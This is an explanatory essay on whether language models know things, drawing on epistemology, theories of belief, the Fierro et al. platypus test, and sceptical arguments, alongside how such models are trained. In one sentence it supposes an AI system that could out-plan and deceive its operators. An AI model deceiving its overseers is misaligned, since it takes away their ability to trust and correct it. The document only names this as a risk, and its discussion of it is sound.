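# Whether AI systems know things, and the two meanings of "AI"

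## What knowing means, and what AI refers to

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the name of a field of research, of the computing methods that came out of it, and of the products that companies build with those methods. In much public writing, "AI" also means a machine whose intelligence matches or exceeds that of people in general, though whether any such machine exists yet is disputed. The verb "know" is ambiguous too. So the sentences "the chatbot knows the capital of France" and "AI could end humanity" can each be true in one sense and false, or at least unproven, in another.

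A chatbot asked "What is the capital of France?" will answer "Paris", and for some purposes that is all "knows" means. *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example from the philosopher John Hawthorne in which someone asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria. The right count seems to be the number who answer "Vienna", whatever their reasons for thinking so. Some philosophers hold that "know" has a lightweight sense that requires only a true belief. Most of these philosophers think it also has a stronger sense, the one philosophers mainly argue about, in which the knower must have good grounds as well. But even the lightweight sense requires a belief, and while nobody doubts that the students believe their answers, it is disputed whether a chatbot does.

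Computer scientists sometimes use a sense of "know" that doesn't require belief. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026), for example, defines the explicit knowledge of a language model (the kind of program at the core of a chatbot) as the set of questions and tasks that it can answer correctly, with high enough probability, using a fixed amount of computation. On that definition, a chatbot that reliably answers "Paris" within that limit knows the capital of France. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) is stricter. It treats the output "Paris" as a string of symbols that nobody can assess as true or false before mapping it to a proposition, that Paris is the capital of France. People who confuse the string with the proposition will credit a model with knowledge because its text is plausible. Two people using these different definitions could agree about every answer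 a chatbot has given and still disagree about whether it knows.

Someone who says "AI could end humanity" is unlikely to have a chess program in mind. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) expected many of the most extreme risks to emerge only with systems that outperform nearly all people at most mental tasks. With weaker or more specialised systems, they thought, the risks come more from what people do with them. Suppose someone argues that AI could end humanity, that a shop's customer-service chatbot is AI, and that the chatbot could therefore end humanity. This argument uses "AI" in two different senses, an error that philosophers call equivocation. It is just as easy to make the error in reverse, by arguing that worry about AI is silly because the chatbot is AI and obviously couldn't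 end humanity.

(It would be too quick, though, to assign every serious danger to future machines. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, record that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.)

### How a language model works

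A language model is a program that developers train to predict the next token in a text, which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) describes the bare model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Given "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over continuations such as "a" or "located". A surrounding program produces a whole answer by repeatedly running the model, picking a token according to these probabilities and adding it to the text. Shanahan points out that the model doesn't do anything without that surrounding program.

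The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers that nobody writes by hand. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing nodes with connections between them, and most of the parameters are the strengths of those connections. During pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and compare each prediction with the token that came next. They usually measure the error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of one half, the error is about 0.69, and if it gave nine tenths, the error is about 0.11. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The process takes weeks or months and covers billions or trillions of examples.

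Predicting text well is demanding. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a text that contains "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a model needs something that does the job of long multiplication. Similarly, training on texts about France strengthens whatever in the parameters makes "Paris" likely in the right places. Shanahan accepts saying that a bare model encodes knowledge, but he thinks it misleading to say that it has beliefs, because it is completely passive.

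Between receiving a text and producing its probabilities, the model computes many intermediate numbers, layer by layer, which are called its internal states. The internal states are new for every input, whereas the parameters change only when developers train the model further. Internal states are hard to interpret, and according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company's researchers do not understand how models do most of what they do. Still, researchers can read and alter some of these states. The VentureBeat article *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* describes one such experiment on Claude, Anthropic's model. Given "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude first formed an internal state that represented Texas and then used it to reach "Austin". When the researchers replaced that internal state with one that represented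 California, the output became "Sacramento".

A model that has only been pre-trained, called a base model, continues text and is not very good at answering people. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI base model that the public ignored until OpenAI released a further-trained version as ChatGPT. In this further training, called post-training, developers give the model dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, and adjust the model's parameters to make the Assistant's lines more helpful and accurate. Some of the feedback comes from people's ratings, and for mathematics and code it can come from automatic checks.

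This makes it less clear what "the chatbot" refers to. Marks and colleagues describe the Assistant as roughly a character in a story that the model generates, though they are unsure how complete this account is. On their account, one can sensibly discuss the character's beliefs even where it would be fraught to attribute beliefs to the model. The product is different from both the model and the character. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A claim that "it" knows something could be about the model, the character or the product, and evidence about one may not apply to another.

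Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers can turn such a model into an agent, a system that takes actions over many steps towards a goal, by giving it tools, such as a web browser, a memory or the means to run code, and software that feeds the results back to it. If an agent looks up the capital of France, its answer may rest entirely on a web page rather than on the model's parameters, so a correct answer is weaker evidence about what the model had learned. However, Shanahan thinks that the word "belief" needs fewer caveats as systems gain abilities of this sort, because the word was originally used for creatures that find things out and then behave differently.

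### Knowing that, knowing how and knowing Paris

"Know" is one of the ten most common verbs in English and allegedly has an equivalent in every human language, according to Hannon's *Knowledge, Concept of*. It has several meanings. If Susan knows that Alyssa is a musician, she has what philosophers call propositional knowledge, which is knowing that something is the case. Knowing who won an election or whether a shop is open is also propositional knowledge, since each means knowing that some answer is true. Philosophers disagree about what this knowledge requires besides truth, though belief and good grounds are the usual candidates. Susan may also know Alyssa or know Vancouver, which is acquaintance with a person or a place.

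A model that has only processed text is not acquainted with Paris in this everyday sense. That alone hardly shows that it lacks propositional knowledge, because many people who have never been near Paris know that it is the capital of France. The lack of acquaintance would matter more under Bertrand Russell's theory, which, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, limits acquaintance to what a person is directly aware of, without inference. Russell held that every proposition we can understand must consist entirely of constituents with which we are acquainted. If he was right, something with no direct awareness of anything would understand no propositions, and it is hard to see how it could know that one is true.

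Knowing how to do something seems to be different again. Suppose a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a pupil, "That is a way you could swim too." The pupil believes her and so knows a truth about how to swim, but would still sink. This example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, counts against intellectualism, the view that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Gilbert Ryle attacked intellectualism in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), and for a long time most philosophers agreed with him. Intellectualists have renewed their defence over the past twenty years. Some reply that the pupil knows the right fact but does not grasp it in the practical way that would let her act on it. Critics find this "practical way" obscure, and some suspect that it is knowing how under another name.

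The dispute matters here because much of the evidence about language models shows what they can do, such as multiply correctly or write code that runs. If doing these things amounts to knowing how, the intellectualists' view implies that the models also know that certain things are the case, while Ryle's view does not. But performance doesn't always involve knowing how. In Ryle's example, a clumsy person and a clown both tumble, but only the clown, who does it on purpose, uses knowledge of how to tumble.

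Knowledge is also distinct from understanding, intelligence and consciousness, though debates about AI tend to lump them together, and a system may have one and lack another. A child who hears from a teacher that ice floats knows that it floats but may not understand why. Intelligence is roughly the ability to learn and to solve problems, and an intelligent person can still be very ignorant. A brilliant mathematician, for example, may never have learned the capital of Austria. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the possibility of a fish or a worm that is aware of its pain but cannot form beliefs. Such an animal would be conscious but know no facts. People keep their knowledge during dreamless sleep, but whether something that had never been conscious could know anything is a much harder question.

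### What the name "AI" covers

Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, find two main current meanings of "AI". One is a research programme that aims at computer-based agents with complex, goal-directed behaviour. The other is the set of methods used in that programme, many of which people now also use far outside it. Erler and Müller think the meaning is broadening towards the methods, because "AI" became a buzzword around 2010 and everyone wanted the label. Some definitions are very broad. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines AI only as "Non-biological intelligence", which fits a chess program and a superhuman mind equally well.

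Some narrower terms are clearer than "AI". Machine learning is a family of methods by which programs improve at a task from data instead of following hand-written rules. Narrow AI is a system for one task or a few similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess. A general-purpose system handles many kinds of task, whether or not it does them well. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Language models are a product of machine learning, and today's chatbots and agents are general-purpose systems. Whether any of them is also AGI depends a good deal on the definition.

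### Breadth, performance and mental states

One can ask how broad any of these systems' abilities are, how those abilities compare with people's, and whether the system has mental states such as knowledge. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

Morris and colleagues' scale rates systems on breadth and performance. Breadth is either narrow or general. Performance runs from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better) through three levels that correspond to the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, up to "superhuman" (better than everyone). They rated AlphaFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, as superhuman and narrow. They rated ChatGPT, as it stood in September 2023, as general but only emerging for most tasks. The ChatGPT rating is long out of date, but the pair still shows that a system can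 rank very high on one measure and low on the other. Chen and colleagues have since argued in *Nature* that leading language models already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence, an argument that *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) calls the strongest statement so far of the view that performance should decide the matter.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the scale treating generality as all or nothing, and propose five levels of generality instead. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) considers it a strength of the scale that Morris and colleagues separately grade autonomy, meaning how much a system does without supervision. People can closely supervise a very capable system or let a mediocre one run with little supervision.

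Morris and colleagues deliberately left mental states off the scale. They define AGI by what a system can do, so it need not think or understand as people do, or be conscious. They chose this definition partly because scientists have no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious. Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which Erler and Müller quote, also leaves open whether the system has conscious experience. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) treats AGI as fundamentally different from "strong AI", an older term for a machine that really does have a mind.

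So Chen and colleagues could be right about general intelligence even if the models know nothing in the philosophers' stronger sense. Proving that the chatbot knows the capital of France would also not show that it is AGI, because knowing one fact requires very little breadth, and even small children can do it. Similarly, a system that could out-plan and deceive its operators might do enormous harm whether or not it "knew" what it was doing.

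Abilities can still be relevant to knowledge. Shanahan ties the concept of belief to behaviour, and on a view like his, what a system can do is part of the case for saying that it believes things. But philosophers with a different view of belief can look at the same abilities and conclude that the system doesn't believe anything.

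## Definitions of knowledge applied to language models

Computer scientists called the contents of programs "knowledge" decades before language models existed, often without deciding whether a program can believe anything. Philosophers usually define knowledge as a kind of belief and argue about what else a belief needs to count as knowledge. Claims about what chatbots know draw on both traditions, and a single claim sometimes mixes the two.

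### Mental words for programs

In older AI research, a knowledge base is a store of facts, written in a formal language, from which a program can draw conclusions. In 1959 John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", proposed a program that would keep sentences about the world in its memory, infer new sentences from them, and do whatever it concluded would advance its goals. In 1978 Patrick Hayes called for an all-out effort to write common sense down in formal logic. *A critique of pure reason* (McDermott, 1987) traces that project back to the work of McCarthy and others. Roughly, such a program knows that water is wet if that sentence is in its store or follows from what is there, and anyone can check this by looking. A language model has parameters instead of a list of sentences, so "it knows that water is wet" has to mean something else.

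McCarthy didn't think a machine needed stored sentences to have beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he calls it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. His best-known example is a thermostat, to which he ascribes three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, the room is too hot, the room is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo, and adds that no one need say it understands the concept of "too cold".

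He conceded that people can understand a thermostat without ascribing these beliefs to it, and said he included the example partly to provoke. The philosopher John Searle called the example his all-time favourite among exaggerated claims for computers, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints.

A more practical example is an operating system that shares one computer among many users and won't run a user's program. The person repairing it might ask whether the system believes that the user has used up a quota, or that it has just run the program. She can often test such guesses without understanding much of the code.

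McCarthy also gave criteria for judging a set of ascribed beliefs. The set should include the obvious consequences of its members, be as consistent as possible, and change sensibly with new observations. It should explain the machine's behavior as an attempt to reach its goals. If the machine makes assertions, they should be among its beliefs, unless we also ascribe to it a goal that involves lying. A smaller set is better if it explains as much, so we ascribe no beliefs to stones. A chatbot would do much better than a thermostat on some of these criteria, since it makes many assertions and most of their obvious consequences are easy to elicit. It may do worse on consistency, because its answers can depend on how the user words the question.

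Allen Newell, another founder of AI research, named this way of describing machines the knowledge level in 1982. Engineers can describe a computer as a set of circuits or as a program that manipulates symbols. At the knowledge level, they describe only its goals, its possible actions and what it knows, and they predict that it will choose actions that its knowledge indicates will serve its goals. Newell defined knowledge as whatever one has to ascribe to the system for those predictions to work, so no particular data structure has to contain it. A language model could therefore have knowledge in Newell's sense without containing a list of sentences, but it would need goals, and it is not obvious that a system that only predicts text has any.

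Drew McDermott had already warned, in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), that such words easily mislead the people who use them. He was attacking his own field, and according to Ireson-Paine, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, he admitted to the mistakes he ridiculed. One of them was to name a routine UNDERSTAND, or a data structure GOAL, after the ability the programmer hoped it would have. McDermott called these names "wishful mnemonics" and proposed giving the routine a meaningless label, such as G0034, to see whether anyone still believed that it understood anything.

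The habit has since spread from programs to tests. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) points out that researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to measure, which has led to headlines that computers read better than people. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) describes how people find it natural to say that a program that extracts information from texts is "reading" them, and then come to believe, without looking closely, that the program does something much like what human readers do.

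McCarthy's proposal can withstand this warning because his criteria can rule out an ascription. The warning applies more strongly to the phrase "knowledge base", since typing a false sentence into a knowledge base does not give the program any knowledge.

### Truth, belief and justification

Under the traditional definition, someone knows a proposition if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. If Mary believes there are five oranges on the table because she counted them, and there are five, then she knows there are five. If she had guessed the number without looking, she would have been right, but without justification, so she would not have known.

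Truth is the easiest of the three conditions for a machine to meet, because it depends on the proposition and not on the knower. "Paris is the capital of France" is true no matter who or what says it. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026) argue in *The Epistemological AI Turn* that language models fail the traditional definition partly because they cannot evaluate truth. But the definition as they state it requires only that the proposition be true, not that the knower be able to evaluate its truth. An inability to evaluate truth could therefore matter only by undermining belief or justification.

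In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that the three conditions are not enough for knowledge. In a similar counterexample from Roderick Chisholm, John looks into a field, sees what appears to be a sheep, and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. The animal is actually a dog, but there is a sheep in the field, hidden from his view. John's belief is true and he has a good reason for it, but hardly anyone would say he knows that there is a sheep in the field.

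Something similar could happen with a chatbot. Suppose a model learned from accurate news reports that a politician is prime minister. After its training ends, she resigns, and a year later she returns to office. A user then asks who the prime minister is and gets the right name. The answer is true and the model's training supported it, but the model would have given the same name during the year she was out of office.

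One response to Gettier is reliabilism, which replaces justification with reliability. A true belief can be knowledge if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't give reasons for it. Krzanowski and Lipińska, who deny that models have human-like knowledge, accept that reliabilism makes it possible to attribute knowledge to animals and machines. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) make that attribution in *AI Wellbeing*. They argue that artificial systems can form beliefs by arbitrarily reliable methods, and that these beliefs can be both sensitive and safe. A belief is sensitive if the believer would not have held it had it been false, and safe if it could not easily have been false.

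John's belief about the sheep is not sensitive, because with no sheep in the field he would still have seen the dog. A chatbot's answer that Paris is the capital of France is sensitive. If France had moved its capital to Lyon in 1950, the training texts would have named Lyon, and presumably so would the chatbot. The answer about the prime minister, like John's belief, is not sensitive. So on this approach a single model may know some facts and not others, depending on whether its answer to each would have changed if the fact had been different.

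One problem with reliabilism is deciding which process to measure. A chatbot might be right nearly every time about capital cities and wrong half the time about the page numbers of obscure books, although the same program produces both kinds of answers. Its reliability depends on whether one counts all its answers or only those about capitals.

The philosopher Laurence BonJour raised another problem by imagining a man who has perfectly reliable clairvoyance but no reason to think that he has it. The man finds himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thought this belief was unjustified, however reliable its source, because from the man's own point of view it might as well be a hunch. Someone who shares that intuition will want more than a record of accurate answers before saying that a chatbot knows something. A reliabilist will reply that young children and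 animals know many things without being able to defend their methods.

### Five definitions for language models

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) translates five definitions from philosophy into conditions that researchers can test on a language model. It was partly a response to the many researchers who had credited a model with knowing a fact if it correctly completed a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". The same model might complete that sentence with "Berlin" but complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". It seems odd to say that the model knows the capital because one wording worked.

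All the translations need some account of belief. Fierro and colleagues say that a model believes a proposition when it assigns that proposition high confidence compared with the alternatives. The comparison is needed because models assign a fairly high probability to almost any grammatical sentence. To find out whether a model believes that Berlin is the capital of Germany, the test is therefore to compare its confidence in "Berlin" with its confidence in "Hamburg", "Munich" and other cities.

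Crispin Sartwell defended in 1992 what seems at first to be the least demanding definition, that knowledge is merely true belief. He could drop justification because he had a strict view of belief, in which a guess is not a belief and a belief exists only as part of a coherent system. Fierro and colleagues turn this coherence into two extra conditions. To know a proposition p, a model must also believe everything that follows logically from p and believe nothing that implies that p is false.

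These conditions are impossible to meet if taken literally. A mathematical theorem cannot be false, so in standard logic it follows from every proposition. A model could then know that Paris is the capital of France only if it believed every mathematical theorem, including the ones nobody has proved yet. No person knows anything by that standard either. Fierro and colleagues sensibly recommend testing a large enough sample of the consequences, but the verdict then depends on which consequences the researcher chooses.

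Justified true belief has a looser requirement on belief but also requires grounds. Fierro and colleagues say that the model, or its inference, must be partially interpretable, meaning that the model can provide a rationale. A researcher might trace the answer to a training text that states the fact, or check a chain of reasoning that leads to it. They also mention a suggestion to use the model's probabilities if they are well calibrated, so that, for example, answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right about 80 per cent of the time. These methods would justify an answer in different ways. A researcher who traces an answer to a good encyclopaedia learns that it had a good source, but the model may have no access to that fact, whereas Mary can remember counting the oranges.

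Timothy Williamson rejects attempts to define knowledge as belief plus other conditions. He takes knowledge as basic and explains belief as something like an attempt to know. This view is hard to turn into a test. Fierro and colleagues suggest that a model knows whatever is in its "knowledge bank", and consider what the bank could be. If it is everything the model outputs, then the model knows whatever it says, including its mistakes. Williamson could not accept this, since he too holds that only truths can be known. If the bank is a separate component inside the model, somebody has to find it, and as of 2024 Fierro and colleagues knew of nobody who had. Some researchers had built dedicated knowledge layers into models, but it was unclear whether anyone could use these layers to determine exactly what a model knew.

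Linda Zagzebski argues that knowledge is belief arising from acts of intellectual virtue. The knower must aim at the truth and reach it because of that aim. In her example, a judge follows an impeccable procedure and finds the accused guilty. The accused is innocent and the evidence was fabricated, but someone has secretly swapped him for the real killer. The judge therefore sentences the right man because of the swap, not because she followed the procedure well.

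Fierro and colleagues require that the cause of a model's belief be "motivated only by truthfulness". They propose looking inside the model to see whether it is recalling a fact or guessing, or whether it separates reliable training data from unreliable data. A researcher could test the latter with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from the model's internal states. Even a successful probe would not settle whether truthfulness was the only motive. Pre-training rewards good predictions of false texts as much as of true ones, and post-training may reward answers that merely please raters, so it is hard to say what being motivated "only" by truthfulness would look like in a model trained this way.

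The last definition comes from J. L. Austin, who connected knowledge with being able to make correct and relevant assertions about a subject. A model knows p only if it believes p and its beliefs about the relevant consequences of p are probably correct. Fierro and colleagues formalize "probably" as a probability above a threshold such as 0.95. One can doubt, for example, that a model knows that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not also know that he lives in Miami. Researchers who edit facts inside models already run tests of this kind. After changing the team that a footballer plays for, they check that the model also changes the league and the country. This definition is much easier to satisfy than full coherence, because the model can be wrong about remote consequences and occasionally about near ones. Someone still has to decide which consequences are relevant, and a lawyer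 and a football fan might choose different ones for the same fact.

### The platypus test

Fierro and colleagues questioned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to show how the definitions lead to different conclusions. They instructed the model to aim to be truthful and had the program pick the most probable token at every step. The model is old and small ("8B" stands for eight billion parameters), so its answers don't show how current models would answer.

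Fierro and colleagues asked Llama whether platypuses are mammals, and it correctly answered yes. They then asked about something that follows from this, that platypuses have hair or fur, and Llama answered that they have soft, woolly fur. These answers are consistent with each other. But Llama also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together contradict its answer that platypuses are mammals.

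The last two answers, that no mammal lays eggs and that platypuses do, together imply that platypuses are not mammals. Llama therefore believed something that implied its correct answer was false, so under the coherent version of true belief it did not know that platypuses are mammals.

Fierro and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for justified true belief. When they asked for a step-by-step explanation, Llama defined mammals as warm-blooded animals that have hair or fur and produce milk, and said that platypuses fit this definition and belong to an unusual group of mammals that lay eggs. This reasoning was correct, so Llama had a justified true belief. It also knew the fact under the predictive definition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true of nearly all mammals and will rarely mislead anyone.

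Fierro and colleagues did not judge whether Llama met the virtue definition, which would have required evidence about how it arrived at its answer. Llama met the definition of knowledge as basic if that means only being able to state a fact, but they thought this reading made knowledge indistinguishable from belief and advised against using it.

The negative verdict is open to doubt because there is a contradiction only if "mammals do not lay eggs" means that no mammal ever does. People say that birds fly while knowing that penguins don't. Llama's step-by-step explanation similarly treats egg-laying as an exception to what most mammals do. But when asked what a mammal is, Llama listed giving birth to live young as a key characteristic and mentioned no exceptions. The answers don't settle whether Llama had a false general belief or a true one that it expressed loosely. A follow-up question,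 such as "Are there any mammals that lay eggs?", would have helped.

If Llama's beliefs about platypuses really were contradictory, the strict definition would imply that Llama knows nothing. Fierro and colleagues don't mention this result, because they combine only two of the beliefs. All three together (platypuses are mammals, no mammals lay eggs, platypuses lay eggs) form a contradiction. In standard logic a contradiction implies everything, including that Paris is not the capital of France, so Llama would not know that it is. People have inconsistent beliefs too, and we don't usually conclude that they know nothing. This seems a good reason to prefer a definition that requires coherence only among related beliefs, as the predictive one does.

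The positive result from the justification test also needs qualifying. Fierro and colleagues note that someone has to verify the reasoning steps before they count as a justification. Even correct steps may have nothing to do with Llama's earlier "yes", which it gave in response to a separate prompt. A student who guesses an answer and then works out a good argument for it is justified only once she has the argument. So at best, the test supports crediting Llama with knowledge at the time it gives the explanation.

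### Theories of belief

All of these verdicts depend on counting high confidence in an answer as belief, which many critics dispute. Krzanowski and Lipińska describe belief as a mental state in which one accepts a proposition as true. They say that machines have no mental states, and that anyone who attributes beliefs to machines is therefore redefining the word. Their conclusion follows from that premise, but the premise needs an argument, and what would support it depends on what kind of thing a belief is.

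One family of theories identifies beliefs with dispositions, which are tendencies to act in certain ways under certain conditions. In Robert Stalnaker's version, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. If Susan wants coffee and believes that the café is open, she will tend to walk there. Stalnaker explains belief and desire in terms of each other, so one has to ascribe them together.

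Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this to agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. The agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. Each had a file, its memory stream, containing English sentences about what it had observed and what it wanted. A program fed the relevant sentences to the language model, which wrote the agent's plans. One agent started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like, and used their replies in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this agent had the tendencies that dispositional theories require, so on those theories it had beliefs and desires.

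The implications are less clear for a language model without such a program. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that bare models have no robotic bodies to act with. Most dispositionalists count speech as action, so a model's answers are some evidence of belief. But Stalnaker's definition also requires desires, and the case for those is weaker when the only behaviour is producing text. A chatbot further trained to be helpful perhaps falls between the bare model and the Smallville agent.

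Eric Schwitzgebel's dispositional theory of belief also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised on learning that one was wrong. On his view, a system with all the right behaviour and reasoning but no consciousness would be a borderline case of a believer. This is one of the few places where whether a system is conscious directly affects whether it knows things. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that most theories of belief don't require any conscious state, and that if intelligent aliens arrived, we could know they had beliefs before finding out whether they were conscious.

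Interpretationists start from the person trying to make sense of the behaviour. For Donald Davidson, what a speaker believes is something that a fully informed interpreter could learn. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance means treating a system as a rational agent, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predicting that it will act on them. Dennett counts any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well as a believer in the fullest sense. This resembles McCarthy's approach and raises the same worry about thermostats. Dennett's answer, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report it, is that the strategy has to explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. McCarthy admitted that a thermostat is easy to understand without mentioning beliefs, so a thermostat would fail this test.

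A chatbot is a much better candidate, since nobody can predict its answers by working through billions of parameters by hand. The short description "It believes that Paris is the capital of France" predicts its answers to hundreds of differently worded questions, and its advice about where to find the French parliament. A rival description is "It produces whatever a well-informed text would contain here." Much of the time the two predict the same words, but they may differ if a user begins a story set in a France whose capital is Lyon, since the model will probably treat Lyon as the capital. A novelist would do the same, and we explain that by saying the novelist is writing fiction. An interpretationist can explain the chatbot's answers the same way, but must then attribute a more complicated set of beliefs and goals to it. If more and more complications are needed, the rival description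 starts to look better.

Representationalists think a belief is an internal state that represents something as being so and has the right effects on reasoning and action. Jerry Fodor required states that can be true or false, that cause things, and that mostly fit the generalisations of everyday psychology, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want. The Smallville agents meet these conditions surprisingly well, because their memory files contain English sentences that directly shape what they do. But the beliefs belong to the whole agent, not to the language model alone, because deleting a file would remove the belief and leave the model unchanged.

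To decide whether the language model itself has beliefs, a representationalist has to look at its internal states. There is some evidence that these represent features of the world, such as colours and locations, but representing something is not enough for believing. In the experiment on Claude, the internal state for Texas that researchers replaced had the right sort of effect on the output. But "Texas" cannot be true or false, and a belief would have to represent something that can be, such as that Dallas is in Texas. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets out conditions that an internal representation would have to meet to count as a belief, and leaves open whether any model has representations that meet them. It concludes that if none does, talking about models' beliefs would probably not be very useful.

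*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* discusses an argument, based on work by the philosopher Helton, that something has beliefs only if it can revise them in response to strong counter-evidence. What a model's parameters encode about the world would then not count as belief, since the parameters stay fixed after training. But the model's internal states can reflect evidence that a user has just supplied, so the argument may rule out lasting beliefs stored in the parameters while allowing short-lived ones during a conversation. These beliefs would be odd, because a revision made in one conversation would not carry over to the next unless the system saved it, for example to a memory file.

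Some theories of belief require more than this. Psychofunctionalists identify belief with whatever plays a certain role in the best scientific theory of human thinking. Since language models are built very differently from people, they may have nothing that plays that role. The usual objection is that this view is chauvinistic, because it would also deny beliefs to an intelligent alien whose mind worked differently.

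### Instrumental knowledge

In January 2026 the philosopher L. A. Paul offered an account of what language models know that revises the traditional definition of knowledge. It replaces ordinary belief with an instrumental kind of belief, and justification with reliability. Goddu, Noë and Thompson reject the idea that models have even an instrumental kind of knowledge.

The condition on belief matters most in this definition. If a state counts as an instrumental belief because of what it does in producing an output, then a model can have such beliefs without assenting to anything. The objection that machines have no mental states then no longer applies, but this is because "belief" has changed its meaning, as Krzanowski and Lipińska predicted it would have to. They made a similar move themselves when they coined "knowledgeS" (the "S" stands for "simulated") for the structured text that models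 produce. Models could, without contradiction, have everything that Paul attributes to them and lack everything that Krzanowski and Lipińska deny them, as long as "belief" means something different in each case.

The condition on justification is a smaller departure, since reliabilists already apply the same standard of reliability to human knowledge. Someone who agrees with BonJour about the clairvoyant will say that a reliable model has something valuable that falls short of knowledge, but would have to say the same about a person in that position.

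Applying the revised concept to people is a fair test of whether it answers the original question. Susan believes that the café is open, and her belief helps get her there. If that is all there is to believing, as a dispositionalist like Stalnaker might say, then instrumental belief is belief, a reliable model that met the condition would know things in the same sense as Susan, and Paul's concept would answer the original question. If Susan's belief also involves assent, or a disposition to have certain experiences, then the concept picks out something she and the model have in common but leaves open whether the model has the rest.

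So the revised concept cannot settle the original question for people who disagree about belief. But many chatbot users care more about whether the system's answers on a subject come from a process they can depend on, and the revised concept does answer that question. A doctor checking a dose has good reason to ask it, and she can answer it without a theory of belief. She does need to know how reliable the system is about doses in particular, since a good record on capital cities wouldn't establish that.

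## Arguments that language models know nothing, and the replies

Some philosophers think that no record of correct answers, however long, could show that a language model knows anything, either because it is the wrong sort of thing to have knowledge or because it learned from the wrong sort of material. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, hold the opposite view about as firmly as anyone. They observe that ChatGPT answers questions, and infer that it must understand them, and so must also have beliefs, knowledge and goals. They have replied to most of the sceptics' arguments, though some of their replies are much better than others.

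### The map and the traffic light

*LLMs don't know anything* (Goddu, Noë and Thompson, 2024), a two-page reply to an earlier paper by Yildirim and Paul on instrumental knowledge, argues that a language model knows nothing because it is a tool that performs our tasks and none of its own. The paper compares it to a map, which has no destination to reach and does not know the way home, and to an abacus, which has no debts to pay and is not clever at arithmetic. It takes knowledge to make and use a map, the paper says, but that knowledge belongs to the people who do so.

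It is hard to deny that language models are tools, but the premise that a tool cannot know things is doubtful. Customs officers train sniffer dogs for a job that matters only to the officers, yet a good dog knows which suitcase smells of drugs. Goddu and colleagues would presumably answer that a dog is a living thing with needs of its own, which the training exploits. If so, the dispute is about whether something must have a stake in the world to know anything about it.

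Cappelen and Dever argue that a model can get aims of its own from its training. Natural selection gave hearts the function of pumping blood by favouring animals whose hearts did it well. Training similarly keeps the parameter settings that score well and changes the ones that don't. This may be right, but a heart has an aim in this sense and knows nothing, so the argument does little to show that models know things.

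The map is also an easy example for the defenders to dismiss, because it does nothing until somebody reads it. A satnav would have been harder for them to dismiss, because it works out routes that nobody has written down, and most people would still hesitate to say that it knows much.

Goddu and colleagues also argue that a model of something can't turn into the thing it models. This is true of a storm, since a simulated one gets nobody wet, but not of a calculator, since a simulated one really does add numbers. The two sides disagree, roughly, about whether knowing is more like raining or more like adding.

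Goddu and colleagues also argue that our knowledge of the world rests on understanding what makes things happen. They hold that people gain this understanding by acting, and that no amount of prediction can supply it. For example, someone who watches green, yellow and red lights come and go on a wall can soon predict the next colour, but she may have no idea that a traffic light outside produces them, or what would make them stop.

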